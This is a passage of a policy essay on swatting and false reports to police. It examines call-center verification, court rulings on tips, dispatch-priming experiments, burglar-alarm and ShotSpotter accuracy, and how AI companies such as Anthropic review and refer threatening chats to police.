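Police are the last people who can catch a false report before armed officers reach someone's door. If they catch most false reports, an AI report that no person has checked does much less harm. But if officers usually set off before anyone checks the tip, a check at the AI company may be the only one that happens in time.

How thoroughly a tip can be checked depends largely on where it arrives. A website flagged the invented Philadelphia tip as spam, and it went no further. A detective can spend weeks checking a written tip about an old killing, but an emergency call center has a minute or two to check a report of a shooting.

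### What a call-taker can check

A call-taker can see the caller's number and usually an estimate of where the phone is. The dispatch software lists earlier calls about the address. A colleague can call the number back, call the house, or look up the property in county records to see whether it fits the caller's description. If the number looks doubtful, the center can ask the phone company about it. The National 911 Program's *Public Safety Information Swatting* (2015) points centers to a list of 24-hour contacts for this.

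Asking the caller another question is often quicker. MEL Safety Institute's *Swatting Critical Training and Mitigation Considerations* (2025), a bulletin for police, suggests asking what color the house is and what vehicles belong there. Someone who is really inside can usually answer at once. According to McLaughlin (2023), a hoax caller who reported violence at Hastings High School in Nebraska made dispatchers suspicious immediately by naming a classroom and a teacher that did not exist.

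No single one of these checks is enough to safely cancel a response. The caller ID may be false. APCO and a partner organization surveyed 766 people in emergency communications between December 2025 and January 2026, and 549 of them named false caller ID as an obstacle to checking calls, according to the Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026). A correct answer about the color of a house is weak evidence that the call is real, since anyone can see the house from the street.

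Phoning the house may not settle whether a tip is true, though New Mexico Public Education Department's *Characteristics of Swatting Calls* (2024) recommends calling the location to corroborate the details. A hostage held at gunpoint may say that everything is fine, and a family asleep at 3 a.m. may not pick up. In Wichita, the sergeant tried similar checks but learned nothing useful before an officer fired.

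### Why officers leave before the checks finish

Someone with a gunshot wound can bleed to death in the time these checks take. Call-takers therefore pass a reported shooting to the dispatcher as soon as they have a location and a type of incident, and they keep asking questions while officers are on their way. APCO's *Swatting* gives the rule as "When in doubt, send them out" and adds that it is not the call-taker's job to question whether a call is legitimate.

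Trey Forgety of the National Emergency Number Association told Bookman (2013) that call centers treat every call "as if it is a legitimate call for help." In 2026, the Public Safety Threat Alliance described the same practice, in which call-takers treat a report as valid until they have definitive proof of a hoax.

Centers are reluctant to act on suspicion because a warning sign can flag more real calls than hoaxes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people report a shooting in a home and 50 of them are lying. If an oddly calm voice, or some other warning sign, turns up in 80% of the hoaxes and 10% of the real calls, it will appear in 40 hoaxes and 95 real calls. A center that ignored those calls would send no help to 95 households that needed it. The same problem arises whenever hoaxes are a small share of calls.

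The sign would still be useful, because in the example it raises the chance of a hoax from 5% to about 30%. A call-taker who suspects a hoax seldom has grounds to keep police away, but can often give them a reason to slow down. Officers who know the risk can park down the street, stay behind cover and phone the resident before anyone goes near the porch.

### Guidance on suspected swatting

Most official guidance follows this approach. In August 2026 the FBI updated its public list of signs that a call may be a hoax. The signs include only one call about an event many people should have noticed, details that are vague or change when someone repeats a question, mispronounced local names, and a caller who sounds calm or seems to be reading a script. The FBI tells people to weigh the signs together, since a real victim may well be confused, alone or strangely calm.

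The *911 PSAP Swatting Poster Template* (2024), from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, tells call-takers to note inconsistencies and follow them up. *Swatting*, from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, explains that repeating questions can expose a changing story. APCO's *What Public Safety Telecommunicators (PSTs) Need to Know About Swatting* adds that call-takers should notify a supervisor and follow their center's written procedure.

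The Public Safety Threat Alliance's survey found that a significant number of centers had no written procedure to follow and that training varied widely. Call-takers with training on swatting reported more confidence in spotting suspicious calls, but the survey did not test whether they spotted them more accurately. A center could test this by asking trained and untrained staff to sort a mix of recorded real and hoax calls.

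The signs are also becoming somewhat less reliable. Diaz (2026) reports in *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers* that swatters increasingly use synthetic voices and sound effects, which make their calls much more believable. In the survey, 262 respondents said that call-takers had encountered what seemed to be AI-generated voices, some of which were recognizable by their flat or robotic delivery.

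If an AI assistant phoned police because its user had typed that he was about to shoot his wife, the call would look like a hoax by the usual signs, even if it were true. The assistant would probably be the only caller, would speak calmly in a synthetic voice, and could not describe the house or what was happening inside. Call-takers who learned to discount such calls would miss real threats, but learning to trust them would make hoaxes easier. A separate channel for AI reports, with a human contact whom police can phone, would spare call-takers this choice.

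### The FBI's database and Seattle's registry

Police would recognize more hoaxes if they knew about earlier swatting incidents and similar calls to other departments. In February 2026 a caller told a law enforcement agency that he had just shot his wife. Deputies went to the address and found that nothing had happened. According to the Public Safety Threat Alliance, the address belonged to an employee of an online gaming company who had already been a swatting victim, and the same phone number had made a similar call to a department in another state.

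The FBI's shared database, which opened on 1 May 2023, is meant to give police a live picture of swatting incidents "from beginning of incident to closeout," according to an FBI flyer (2023). Police forces with access to an FBI online portal can join, as can partners in fusion centers, which are state and regional offices that share intelligence.

Users of the FBI's swatting database logged 129 incidents in about its first two months, according to The Hill's *FBI launches national ‘swatting’ database amid rising incidents* (2023), and Fox News later reported a total of more than 200. Neither figure shows whether an entry ever reached officers in time to change what they did. Three years after the database opened, only 152 of the survey's 766 respondents said they notified the FBI of swatting incidents, while 445 wanted a unified national database. Many of them may not know the FBI has one,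 or may work in call centers that are separate from the police and cannot easily use it.

The survey also suggests that swatting is more common than the older estimates of several hundred to 1,000 calls a year. Of the respondents, 473 reported one to five incidents in the past year, 100 reported six to ten, and 68 reported more than ten. Counting only the lowest number in each range gives a total of 1,821 incidents. Some respondents may work at the same center and have counted the same calls, but the survey covered only some of the country's several thousand centers.

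Records of school swatting are unreliable. For the 2023–24 school year, the Public Safety Threat Alliance cites more than 850 verified swatting calls, while Florence (2026), in *Federal Swatting Guidance Says Treat Every Threat as Credible*, cites a figure of 158 from the news site K-12 Dive, down from 446 the year before. The two sources probably count different things, since one hoaxer may call several schools, but a fivefold gap makes it hard to tell whether any countermeasure is working.

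In 2018, Seattle trained officers and call-takers and created a registry where residents could warn police that someone might try to swat them, according to NBC Chicago. Route Fifty's *Trying to Stop 'Swatting,' a City Creates a Registry* (2019) describes it as the first of its kind in the United States. The registry began as a workaround in which residents had to register as though they were a company, using software built for businesses, and type their "swatting concerns" into a notes field (Fortune, 2018).

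If someone later reports an emergency at a registered address, the responding officers see the warning. They still go to the address (Sadiq, 2018, *Seattle Police Launch An Online Anti-Swatting Registry*). This is sensible, because a person whom strangers have threatened may also have a real emergency.

It is not known whether the registry has prevented any injuries. It could help streamers, politicians and people who have already been falsely reported, such as the couple in Baytown. It would not have helped Andrew Finch, who did not know that strangers were arguing about his address. Like Finch, people whose chats a company misreads have no reason to expect police, so they have no reason to register.

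### What the Supreme Court requires of a tip

American courts have carefully considered unverified tips, mostly in cases where the police turned out to be right. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young Black man in a plaid shirt was standing at a particular Miami bus stop with a gun. Officers found three young men there, including a 15-year-old in a plaid shirt. The officers saw no gun and nothing suspicious, but they searched him and found a gun in his pocket.

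The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the search was unlawful. The caller had accurately described the suspect's appearance, which anyone could see, but the officers had no reason to believe the caller knew about a hidden gun. The Court refused Florida's request for an exception for tips about firearms, partly because such an exception would let anyone harass an enemy by phoning in a false report about a gun. The FBI's article described a similar tactic, swatting, eight years later.

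*Navarette v. California* (2014) went the other way. A woman told 911 that a pickup truck had just run her off the road, and she gave its license plate number. Officers found the truck, followed it for about five minutes without seeing any bad driving, then stopped it and found 30 pounds of marijuana. By five votes to four, the Court upheld the stop, though it called the case a close one. The majority trusted the call for three main reasons:

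- The woman claimed to have seen the dangerous driving herself.
- She reported it almost immediately, which left little time to invent a story.
- She used 911, which records and can trace calls, so a liar would have reason to fear getting caught.

A report from a named company would be more credible than the anonymous call in *J.L.* in some ways. Police can phone the company to confirm that it sent the report, question its staff and hold it responsible if it lies. The company also has direct evidence of what somebody typed. But *J.L.* requires a tip to be reliable about the crime itself, and a chat alone seldom proves that. The company may also report a message days after someone wrote it. A judge would probably accept a detailed plan to shoot a named person that evening as grounds to stop the user on the way, but would be more skeptical of a vague threat from last month.

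An unsigned message from an AI agent would be much weaker. If it merely claimed that a man at a bus stop had a gun, *J.L.* would bar a search based on the message alone. If it described seeing a crime, it might appear to satisfy *Navarette*, even though the model had seen nothing. The Court's argument that traceable callers risk punishment for lying would also fail unless a person or company is responsible for the message and can be punished for it. The Supreme Court has not yet decided a case about a tip from an AI system.

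Neither ruling would stop armed officers from turning up. Both rest on the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures, and driving to a house is not a search or a seizure. American patrol officers carry guns on nearly every call, and they may walk up to a front door and knock, as any visitor may. *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006) also lets them enter a home without a warrant if they reasonably believe that someone inside is seriously hurt or soon will be.

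The Court applied that rule again in *Case v. Montana* (2026). A woman had told police that her former boyfriend was threatening to kill himself and that she had heard what might be a gunshot. Officers went to his house, saw an empty holster through a window, and eventually went in to help him. Although they had corroborated part of the tip, one of them shot him when he came out of a closet holding a dark object. He survived, and the Court unanimously held that the entry was lawful.

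Courts usually penalize an unlawful search by throwing out the evidence police found. That helps a defendant who had a gun or drugs, but an innocent victim of a false report has no evidence to throw out and can only sue afterward.

### How England decides whether to send guns

In England and Wales most police officers do not carry firearms, so sending armed officers is a separate decision. A trained commander normally has to authorize it, and must have reason to suppose that officers may need to protect someone from a person who has a gun or is otherwise exceptionally dangerous. The commander is also responsible for assessing how reliable the tip is.

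This probably would not keep armed officers away from a convincing hoax, because a caller who says he has shot his father and taken hostages gives a commander reason to suppose there is a gun. But English police would usually send unarmed officers to a home after a vague report that, in the United States, might bring two armed patrol officers.

Armed police in England and Wales take part in roughly 18,000 operations a year, and in most years they fire at people in about ten or fewer. The authorization rule can't fully explain this low number, because far fewer residents own guns and officers have less reason to expect one. The rule also doesn't prevent every mistake. In 2005, London police killed Jean Charles de Menezes on an Underground train after surveillance officers mistook him for a man who had tried to set off a bomb the day before.

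Official advice to schools differs in a similar way. On 25 September 2026 the US education and justice departments told schools to treat every threat as credible when it arrives, according to Florence. Three months earlier, according to *Email attacks* (Walker, 2026), England's education department had told schools and colleges not to lock down over a threatening email unless police actively recommended it or leaders judged it a proportionate response to an immediate physical threat. The English advice should lead to fewer needless lockdowns than the American advice, but it risks a slow reaction to the rare email that is real.

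### Taylor's dispatch priming experiment

American officers often set off before anyone has checked a report, so what they hear on the way matters a great deal. Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* gives the fullest account of Paul Taylor's simulator experiment, which measured the effect of that information. "Priming" means that earlier information affects how someone interprets what they see next.

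Taylor recruited 306 serving officers, according to the abstract of *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*. They came from 18 agencies in two states, and most were male patrol officers, with an average of 11 years on the job. Each stood alone with a laser pistol in front of a blank screen and heard a dispatcher describe a possible trespasser, an unfamiliar white man walking around a house and looking in the windows.

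About 100 officers heard nothing more. While the others were supposedly on their way, Taylor randomly gave them either the update about a gun or the one about a cellphone. A video then showed a man who fitted the description, facing the officer with his hands in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds he quickly pulled out an object and pointed it at the officer. For about half the officers it was a phone, held as if to film them, and for the rest it was a handgun.

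Among officers who saw the phone, 62% fired if the dispatcher's update had mentioned a gun, 28% if there was no update, and 6% if the update had mentioned a phone. Every officer who saw the handgun fired, whatever the dispatcher had said.

Taylor attributes the errors to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits what one already believes. He rejects the idea that officers simply shoot whenever they are unsure, because accurate information made them much less likely to shoot (*Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information*). The officers seem to have been trying to judge the situation correctly, and the false update misled them.

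Reassuring information may also be dangerous. Taylor noticed that officers who expected a phone fired much later when the man drew a gun. He did not present this as a measured result, but a delay like that could get an officer killed. A dispatcher who played down every report to protect innocent residents would put officers at risk.

The experiment was well designed but small. About 50 officers in each group saw the phone, so the 62% is about 31 people. With a standard margin of error, the increase over officers who got no update could be anywhere from about 16 to 52 percentage points, and even 16 would be worrying.

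The setting also made mistakes likely. The man in the video thrust a dark object at officers who had no partner, and he could not respond to anything they said. In a real encounter, they might have taken cover or had more time. The percentages therefore cannot be used to predict how many people police will shoot after a false report.

### Other tests of what officers hear

An earlier laboratory study found a smaller effect. In *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac showed 51 officers and 102 students photographs of men holding guns or harmless objects and gave them 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot." On half the trials, a message first told them that the man was armed, which was true three times out of four. The message raised the error rate from about 15% to 20% when the man was unarmed and lowered it from 22%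 to 16% when he had a gun.

Relying on the message was reasonable because it was usually right. Officers in the field also get information from dispatch that is usually right, so a police force can't just train them to ignore it. Johnson and colleagues estimate that dispatch had told officers whether the person was armed in 55% of the police shootings recorded in a *Guardian* database. They also cite the director of a Michigan call center, who warned that some callers falsely report weapons to get police to come faster.

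Forepaugh's simulation-based thesis, *Implicit Attitudes, Explicit Attitudes, and Priming* (2020), found that the threat in the dispatch message mattered more to the decision than the suspect's race. The analysis was preliminary, but it agrees with Taylor's result.

A later virtual reality experiment found that a priming message had no significant effect on people's responses. Potts, Hawken and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual reality for law enforcement training*, tested 77 volunteers at a policing conference. Only about half worked in law enforcement, and the experiment divided all 77 among four combinations of message and object. With so few people, it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and people who attend a conference on evidence-based policing may be unusually alert to this kind of mistake. The experiment is a reason to doubt the exact size of the effect Taylor found, but a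 weak reason to doubt that the effect exists. Nobody seems to have repeated Taylor's experiment with a similar number of officers.

### Why a confident AI report could have the same effect

Taylor's officers reacted to a short statement about a weapon without any way of knowing its source. An AI report could easily supply such a statement. In the Florida case, a man told ChatGPT that he had bought three guns, and his lawyer later said he owned none. A report that "the user wrote that he has bought three guns" would be accurate, but if an AI-written summary shortened this to "subject has three guns," officers would hear an unverified claim that there were guns in the house.

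If a company tells police which claims are unconfirmed, officers will hear this only if the call-taker and dispatcher pass it on. In the Tamir Rice case, the caller said the gun was "probably fake", but the officers were not told. Dispatchers will probably not relay a caveat that appears in the fourth paragraph of a referral. It would be safer to put the caveat in the same sentence as the threat, for example "User wrote that he owns a rifle; no one has confirmed this."

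It is unclear how much this would help, because none of Taylor's groups heard a message that clearly expressed doubt. Their updates said what the man "appeared" to be holding, and the officers evidently gave that word little weight. Someone could repeat the experiment with two more groups. One would hear that a chatbot company had reported a man with a gun, and the other would also hear that nobody had seen the weapon. If the second group shot the man with the phone about as rarely as officers who had no update, better wording would remove much of the danger. If it shot him nearly as often as the group that heard about a gun, companies and police would have to verify the report before sending officers. The test should include a man who really draws a gun, to measure how much the caveat slows officers down.

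Finding out how often police catch false reports in practice would take records of real AI reports, since an experiment can't show it. The records would have to include what the call center checked before officers arrived, what officers heard, whether they drew their guns and what they found. The most useful figure would be the share of false reports that police recognized before anyone reached the door. Neither the AI companies nor the police currently publish it.

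## Whether human review stops false AI reports

Police often set off before they have checked a tip, so it is important that a company's reviewers catch false reports first. How much they help depends on how many harmless conversations reach them and how often they wrongly report one to police.

### How accurate reviewers have to be

As an illustration, suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. A classifier catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people, so fewer than 1% of its flags are real. If human reviewers pass on 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones, police get 81 real reports and 100 false ones, so about 45% of the reports are real.

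This is much better than sending police the raw flags, but they still receive the names of 100 people who were never going to hurt anyone. Nineteen attackers also go unreported, ten because the classifier missed them and nine because a reviewer dismissed them.

Actual reviewers may be less accurate than this, or may strike a different balance between missing real flags and passing on false ones. If they pass on a fraction *k* of the real flags and a fraction *m* of the false ones, the share of flags reaching police that are real is 90*k* ÷ (90*k* + 10,000*m*).

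| Real flags kept | False flags passed on | Real reports | False reports | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| 70% | 1% | 63 | 100 | 39% |
| 90% | 5% | 81 | 500 | 14% |
| 90% | 10% | 81 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 54 | 10 | 84% |

The share of reports that are false depends much more on how often reviewers report harmless people than on how often they miss attackers, because harmless people far outnumber attackers. Even if reviewers correctly cleared nine in ten harmless conversations, over 90% of their reports would be false.

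A 1% error rate is also harder to reach than it seems, because the classifier has already set aside the obviously harmless conversations. The 10,000 false flags are mostly jokes, stories and outbursts that read like threats. Reviewers see the same text as the classifier and may well make the same mistakes.

Laboratory work suggests that tired reviewers will tend to miss real threats. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In the example, too, about 1% of the flags are real. Reading a chat is not much like searching a picture, but people who see a hundred harmless cases for every real one probably get used to dismissing flags.

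Fear of blame, by contrast, pushes reviewers toward reporting. After Tumbler Ridge, reviewers at chatbot companies know what a wrong dismissal can lead to. Unpublished's *Why Forcing AI Companies to Report Violent Threats Might Be a Mistake* argues that a legal duty to report would add to that pressure. A company's error rate therefore depends partly on which mistakes it punishes its reviewers for.

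The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) puts OpenAI's weekly users at 800 million, eight times as many as in the example. At that scale, the example would produce about 1,450 referrals, but OpenAI made a little over 200 in the third quarter of 2026. Its reviewers may be stricter than the imaginary ones, or its software may flag fewer people, but the total alone can't show which.

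### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

At Kenwood High School in Maryland, a reviewer found the error, but police came anyway. Taki Allen, 16, was outside the school with friends after football practice. He finished a bag of Doritos and put the empty bag in his pocket.

At around 7 p.m. the school's gun-detection software flagged an image of him. A person at the vendor, Omnilert, thought the image showed a gun and forwarded it to the school system "within seconds," along with a short video and the camera's location. The school system's security department reviewed the alert, confirmed there was no weapon and canceled it. Omnilert says this happened "within moments" of the alert.

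The principal, Kate Smith, had also received the alert but did not know it had been canceled. She told the school resource officer, who called the county police. Allen told The Baltimore Banner that minutes after he put the bag away, several officers pulled up, pointed guns at him and shouted at him to get on the ground. His grandfather counted eight guns. The officers handcuffed Allen, bent him over the hood of a police car and searched him.

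Two people or teams had reviewed the image by then, and the first got it wrong. Omnilert's spokesman blamed the lighting, the color of the bag and the way Allen held it, and said that most people would still see a gun in the picture. Police showed Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert has not released the image, citing its privacy policy.

The security department's review caught the false report, but the officers never received the result. County police said they responded appropriately to the information they had, which is probably fair, since that information was out of date.

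Spokespeople for Omnilert and the school system said the technology had worked as intended. A log that records only what reviewers decided would support that claim, because it would show that staff correctly canceled a false alert. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* (2025) quotes county councilman Izzy Patoka, who called for the schools to reassess their procedures. A simple improvement would be for the software to send each cancellation to everyone who received the alert. The school system responded by restating that administrators should deal directly with central security staff, but this relies on a principal remembering to do so while she thinks a student has a gun.

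Chatbot companies need a similar arrangement. If a reviewer discovers an hour after a referral that the threat came from a novel, the company has to reach the officer driving to the house, and it may have only the number of the agency it first contacted.

### Burglar alarms in Salt Lake City

American police have decades of experience with burglar alarms, which also report crimes automatically. Rana Sampson's *False Burglar Alarms*, a guide for police forces, puts the share of false alarms at 94% to 98%. Pets, bad wiring and owners who forget the code cause many of these false alarms.

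Some cities responded to false burglar alarms by sending police only after someone had checked. Salt Lake City adopted this policy, called verified response, in December 2000. The alarm company sends a private guard, and police come only if the guard or another witness finds signs of a break-in. Before the change, officers answered roughly 8,000 burglar alarms a year, more than 99% of them false. The following year they answered under 1,000, a drop of about 90%.

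The fall in calls shows that police saved a lot of time. It is weaker evidence that the checks were accurate, because calls would have fallen just as far if careless guards had missed real burglaries. Supporters say burglary did not rise noticeably in the city. Dallas adopted the policy for businesses in 2006 but dropped it within about two years amid complaints about burglaries.

Seattle made a similar change in October 2024. Its police had answered about 13,000 alarms without supporting evidence in 2023, and fewer than 4% led to an arrest or a crime report. The department now requires video, audio, a witness or a panic button before it sends officers.

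Cities with verified response generally exempt panic buttons, as Seattle does, because a person has to press them. Police in these cities treat a panic button signal as a call for help, but they need someone to check a motion sensor's alarm first. An AI report about a user's messages is more like the motion sensor's alarm.

The comparison has limits. People can die if police respond late to a gunman, whereas a late response to a burglar usually means the owner loses some property. The guard can also go and look for evidence independent of the sensor, such as a broken window, while a chat reviewer can seldom check the scene.

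### ShotSpotter in Chicago

ShotSpotter's human reviewers go over the same evidence as its software, much as a chatbot company's reviewers do. The company, which renamed itself SoundThinking in 2023, places microphones around a city. When several pick up a loud bang, software works out where it came from and whether it sounds like gunfire. An employee then listens to the recording, looks at the shape of the sound wave and decides, usually within a minute, whether to alert police.

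Chicago's inspector general published an analysis of ShotSpotter in August 2021. Between January 2020 and May 2021, police recorded 50,176 alerts that the company's staff had approved as probable gunshots. Officers found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%.

ShotSpotter replied that the analysis did not reflect on its accuracy, which it put at 97%, citing an audit by the consultancy Edgeworth Analytics. It argued that an alert can be right even if officers find nothing. This objection is reasonable, because the shooter may have left before police came, a revolver doesn't eject its casings, and a bullet fired into the air may never be found.

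But the company's 97% figure has a worse problem, because it comes from an audit that ShotSpotter paid for and that counted an alert as correct unless a police customer reported a mistake. Officers who search an empty street and find nothing have little reason to report an error, and often can't know whether there was one. So 9.1% is a minimum for the share of alerts that were real, and 97% is close to a maximum. That range is too wide to show whether the reviewers are any good.

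A 2024 audit by New York's city comptroller separated gunshot alerts that police disproved from those they couldn't confirm. Of 940 alerts in June 2023, officers confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded and could not confirm or rule out the other 771. Among the alerts with a definite answer, 72% were real. That figure probably overstates the alerts' accuracy, because a single casing can prove that someone fired a gun, but police can rarely prove that nobody did.

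Reviewers can also overrule the software. In a Chicago murder case from 2020, defense lawyers said the software had labeled a sound as a firework and an employee had changed the label to a gunshot. The victim had been shot, so the employee may have corrected a mistake. But prosecutors relied on the alert, and the defendant spent about eleven months in jail before they dropped the case for lack of evidence.

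Connealy, Piza and colleagues (2024) compared Chicago districts that got ShotSpotter gunshot sensors with similar areas that didn't. Police recovered more guns where they had the sensors, but the researchers found no reduction in shootings. Topper and Ferrazares found that after a Chicago district got ShotSpotter, dispatchers took about a minute longer to send officers to the most urgent 911 calls, and officers arrived nearly two minutes later than before. Officers who were out checking alerts could not answer those calls. A false AI report can also hurt people by delaying the response to other emergencies, even if everyone at the reported address is unharmed.

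The inspector general also found that some officers treated the number of alerts in a neighborhood as a reason to stop or search people there. If many of those alerts were mistaken, the mistakes affected people who had nothing to do with any alert.

Armed officers who expect gunfire can also mistake another loud noise for a shot. In January 2024, Chicago officers were investigating an alert when they heard a bang from a backyard, and one of them fired at a boy who was setting off fireworks but missed. Chicago stopped using the alert system that September.

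### Three people Anthropic reported

Anthropic's referrals from August to November 2026 show what happens when reviewers work from a chat. (The invented Philadelphia tip was a different matter, because no person at the company had seen it.)

The first concerned a user in San Francisco who told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought an AR-15 rifle, and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned the account and told San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. The man told The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, that he had been joking. He had not been arrested or charged when the site published its story on 4 September.

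Nearly four days passed between the message and the report, though a spokesperson said the company's process had worked as intended. If reviewers believed that a man with a rifle meant to kill people at their own office, they should not have waited past Monday to tell police. The software may not have flagged the message until after the weekend, or the staff may have doubted it at first. Anthropic could warn its own guards while it decided, but an intended victim outside the company would not have had that protection.

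The company had good reason to take threats seriously. Days after the man's messages, guards stopped someone in its lobby who said an executive would be killed.

The second referral moved faster. At 5:10 a.m. on Saturday 26 September, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Shortly after 1 a.m. the next day, she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, reviewers read them, and the company reported her. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that deputies arrested her at home without incident. By 30 September, she faced a felony charge. She later said she used AI as a "diary."

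*Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the charge as a second-degree felony, which in Florida can bring up to 15 years in prison. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, the hearing where a defendant enters a plea, for 2 November. There seems to be no public report of a verdict.

The diary explanation could matter in court because the Florida law covers a written threat to carry out a mass shooting if the writer sends it in a way that lets another person view it. A paper diary in a drawer would not normally meet that test. Her lawyer could argue that she thought only a machine would read her messages, and prosecutors could reply that Anthropic's terms allow people to read them. A conviction would not necessarily show that she was going to attack anyone.

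In the third case, a man in his 40s in South Korea got annoyed with Claude's answers on the afternoon of 24 November. He wrote that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and that he would send explosives by freight (김, 2026, *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?*). Anthropic gave his message and user information to the FBI, which passed them to South Korea's national police. The police traced him through his IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

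Officers came to his apartment in Namyangju, near Seoul, at about 11 a.m. on 2 December, with a tactical unit on standby. They found no explosives. He told them he had been angry and had cursed at the AI as a joke. The details suggest a search with armed police held in reserve, although the headline of New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) calls it a raid. Holding the tactical unit back is much safer than sending it in first.

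Reports differ on whether the matter is over. Police told the news agency AFP, whose story New Vision carried, that they had closed the case. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026), citing The Korea Herald, reports that authorities were still considering whether the man had committed a crime. 环球时报's *韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (2026) reports that police had ended their work at the scene and had not yet opened a formal case. Officers probably decided he was not dangerous and left the legal question open. He had not been charged as of 3 December.

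Nearly eight days passed between his message and the visit. 김 reports that Anthropic alerted the FBI immediately, so most of the delay came afterward. If he had shipped a bomb on 24 November, it could have reached California before the visit. The delay suggests either that the agencies did not find the threat very alarming or that the route through two countries is too slow for more alarming threats.

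The chat presumably showed that his anger began with Claude's answers, which makes a joke or an outburst more likely. But ruling out explosives in the apartment still required a search, which was over quickly. A cautious reviewer might defend referring a threat of that kind even while thinking the man was probably harmless, though a system that sends a tactical unit after every such outburst is harder to defend.

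As far as the public knows, none of the three people was about to attack anyone, but this is only weak evidence against Anthropic's reviewers. If 45% of a company's referrals were real, as in the example, three in a row would still be false about one time in six. The woman's case is also unresolved, and nobody can rule out that a police visit prevented an attack. These are also only the referrals that reporters found out about. *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* (Downing, 2026) counted hers in its headline as at least the third such conversation to reach police since August.

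Two of the three people threatened Anthropic, and the third threatened the agency whose deputies arrested her. Staff who might be among the victims have an obvious reason to report a doubtful threat, but they may be less quick to report one against a stranger's former wife. Anthropic could test this by comparing how often its reviewers refer threats against the company with how often they refer equally specific threats against other people.

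### What the companies disclose about review

Outsiders can't make that comparison, and they have trouble learning even the rules that reviewers follow. In *AI Accomplices?*, Susan Ariel Aaronson, a research professor at George Washington University, and her former colleague Michael Moreno examined what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta say on their websites about violent content. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published the paper on 23 November 2026.

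*Claude Can't Report You* uses the CIGI paper to criticize Anthropic. The company publishes no threshold and does not say who decides to call police, how quickly, or what happens to the conversations that reviewers dismiss.

Anthropic's published rules also leave some doubt about when it would report a threat. Constantin reports that the company's privacy policy, in force since 10 September, allows it to share personal data if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. Radar Digital describes a narrower exception in the company's data-sharing policy, for emergencies with an imminent risk of death or physical harm. The Korean threat fits the first description easily, but fits the second only if a reviewer took it at face value. Neither rule is a useful referral threshold, because both set out when Anthropic is allowed to share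 data, and a company may decide not to report many of the people it has permission to report.

Websites are the right place to look for what companies disclose, but they can't show how staff behave. A company could ignore the procedure it publishes, or follow a careful one that it keeps secret. The CIGI paper also leaves out OpenAI, which has disclosed far more referrals than Anthropic. Including Meta is useful because anyone can download its Llama models and run them on their own computer. No Meta employee will see those conversations, so there is no company review to disclose.

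Nine months earlier, Aaronson and Moreno's *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) had described a related problem, that accountability in AI companies is spread among executives and system designers. The dispute over whether OpenAI's leaders overruled its safety staff before Tumbler Ridge is an example. If a company publishes only its final decision, outsiders can't tell whether reviewers or their bosses made it.

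*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, concludes that governments do too little to oversee how companies decide what to disclose to police. Inspectors could read companies' rules and a sample of their decisions without making either public. This would meet the objection that dangerous users could learn what to avoid typing if the threshold were published.

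### Figures that would show whether review works

The law professor Michael Geist, on michaelgeist.ca (2026), called for annual reports that give the total number of disclosures to governments and police. Totals would help, but they would not show how many of those disclosures were correct. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) instead presents case studies of misuse that the company disrupted. Case studies can explain how a threat worked, but companies choose which ones to publish and are unlikely to include their own mistakes.

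To judge reviewers, outsiders would need figures for each stage:

- how many conversations the software flagged, how many a person read, and how many the company referred
- what police found in each case, with "no threat" and "could not tell" as separate answers
- whether officers visited, searched, drew weapons or made an arrest
- the time from the message to the flag, from the flag to the referral, and from the referral to the police response
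- how many referrals the company withdrew, and whether the withdrawal reached officers before they arrived

The second item matters most, and ShotSpotter's history shows why it needs two answers. Every company will look accurate if a report counts as correct unless police say otherwise, and very inaccurate if a report counts as false whenever police find no weapon.

An arrest is weak evidence that the reviewers were right. In the Florida case, the charge rests largely on messages they had already read, so using it to confirm their judgment would count the same evidence twice. A gun bought the day before, a map of the building or a message to a friend would be better evidence, because it would come from outside the chat.

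None of these figures would reveal the attackers whom reviewers dismissed. Having a second team reread a random sample of dismissed flags is a poor way to find them, because real threats are so rare. In the example, reviewers dismiss 9,909 flags, nine of which are real. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about one of the nine on average, and would miss all of them nearly 40% of the time. A company that found none could wrongly conclude that its reviewers never dismiss real threats.

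A better test would slip known cases into the reviewers' queue. Testers could take conversations from court cases in which the user went on to attack someone, change the names, and mix them with violent fiction, song lyrics and angry jokes whose authors can confirm they meant no harm. The reviewers would not be told which cases are tests. With 200 of each kind, the company could estimate how many real threats its staff catch and how many harmless people they would report.

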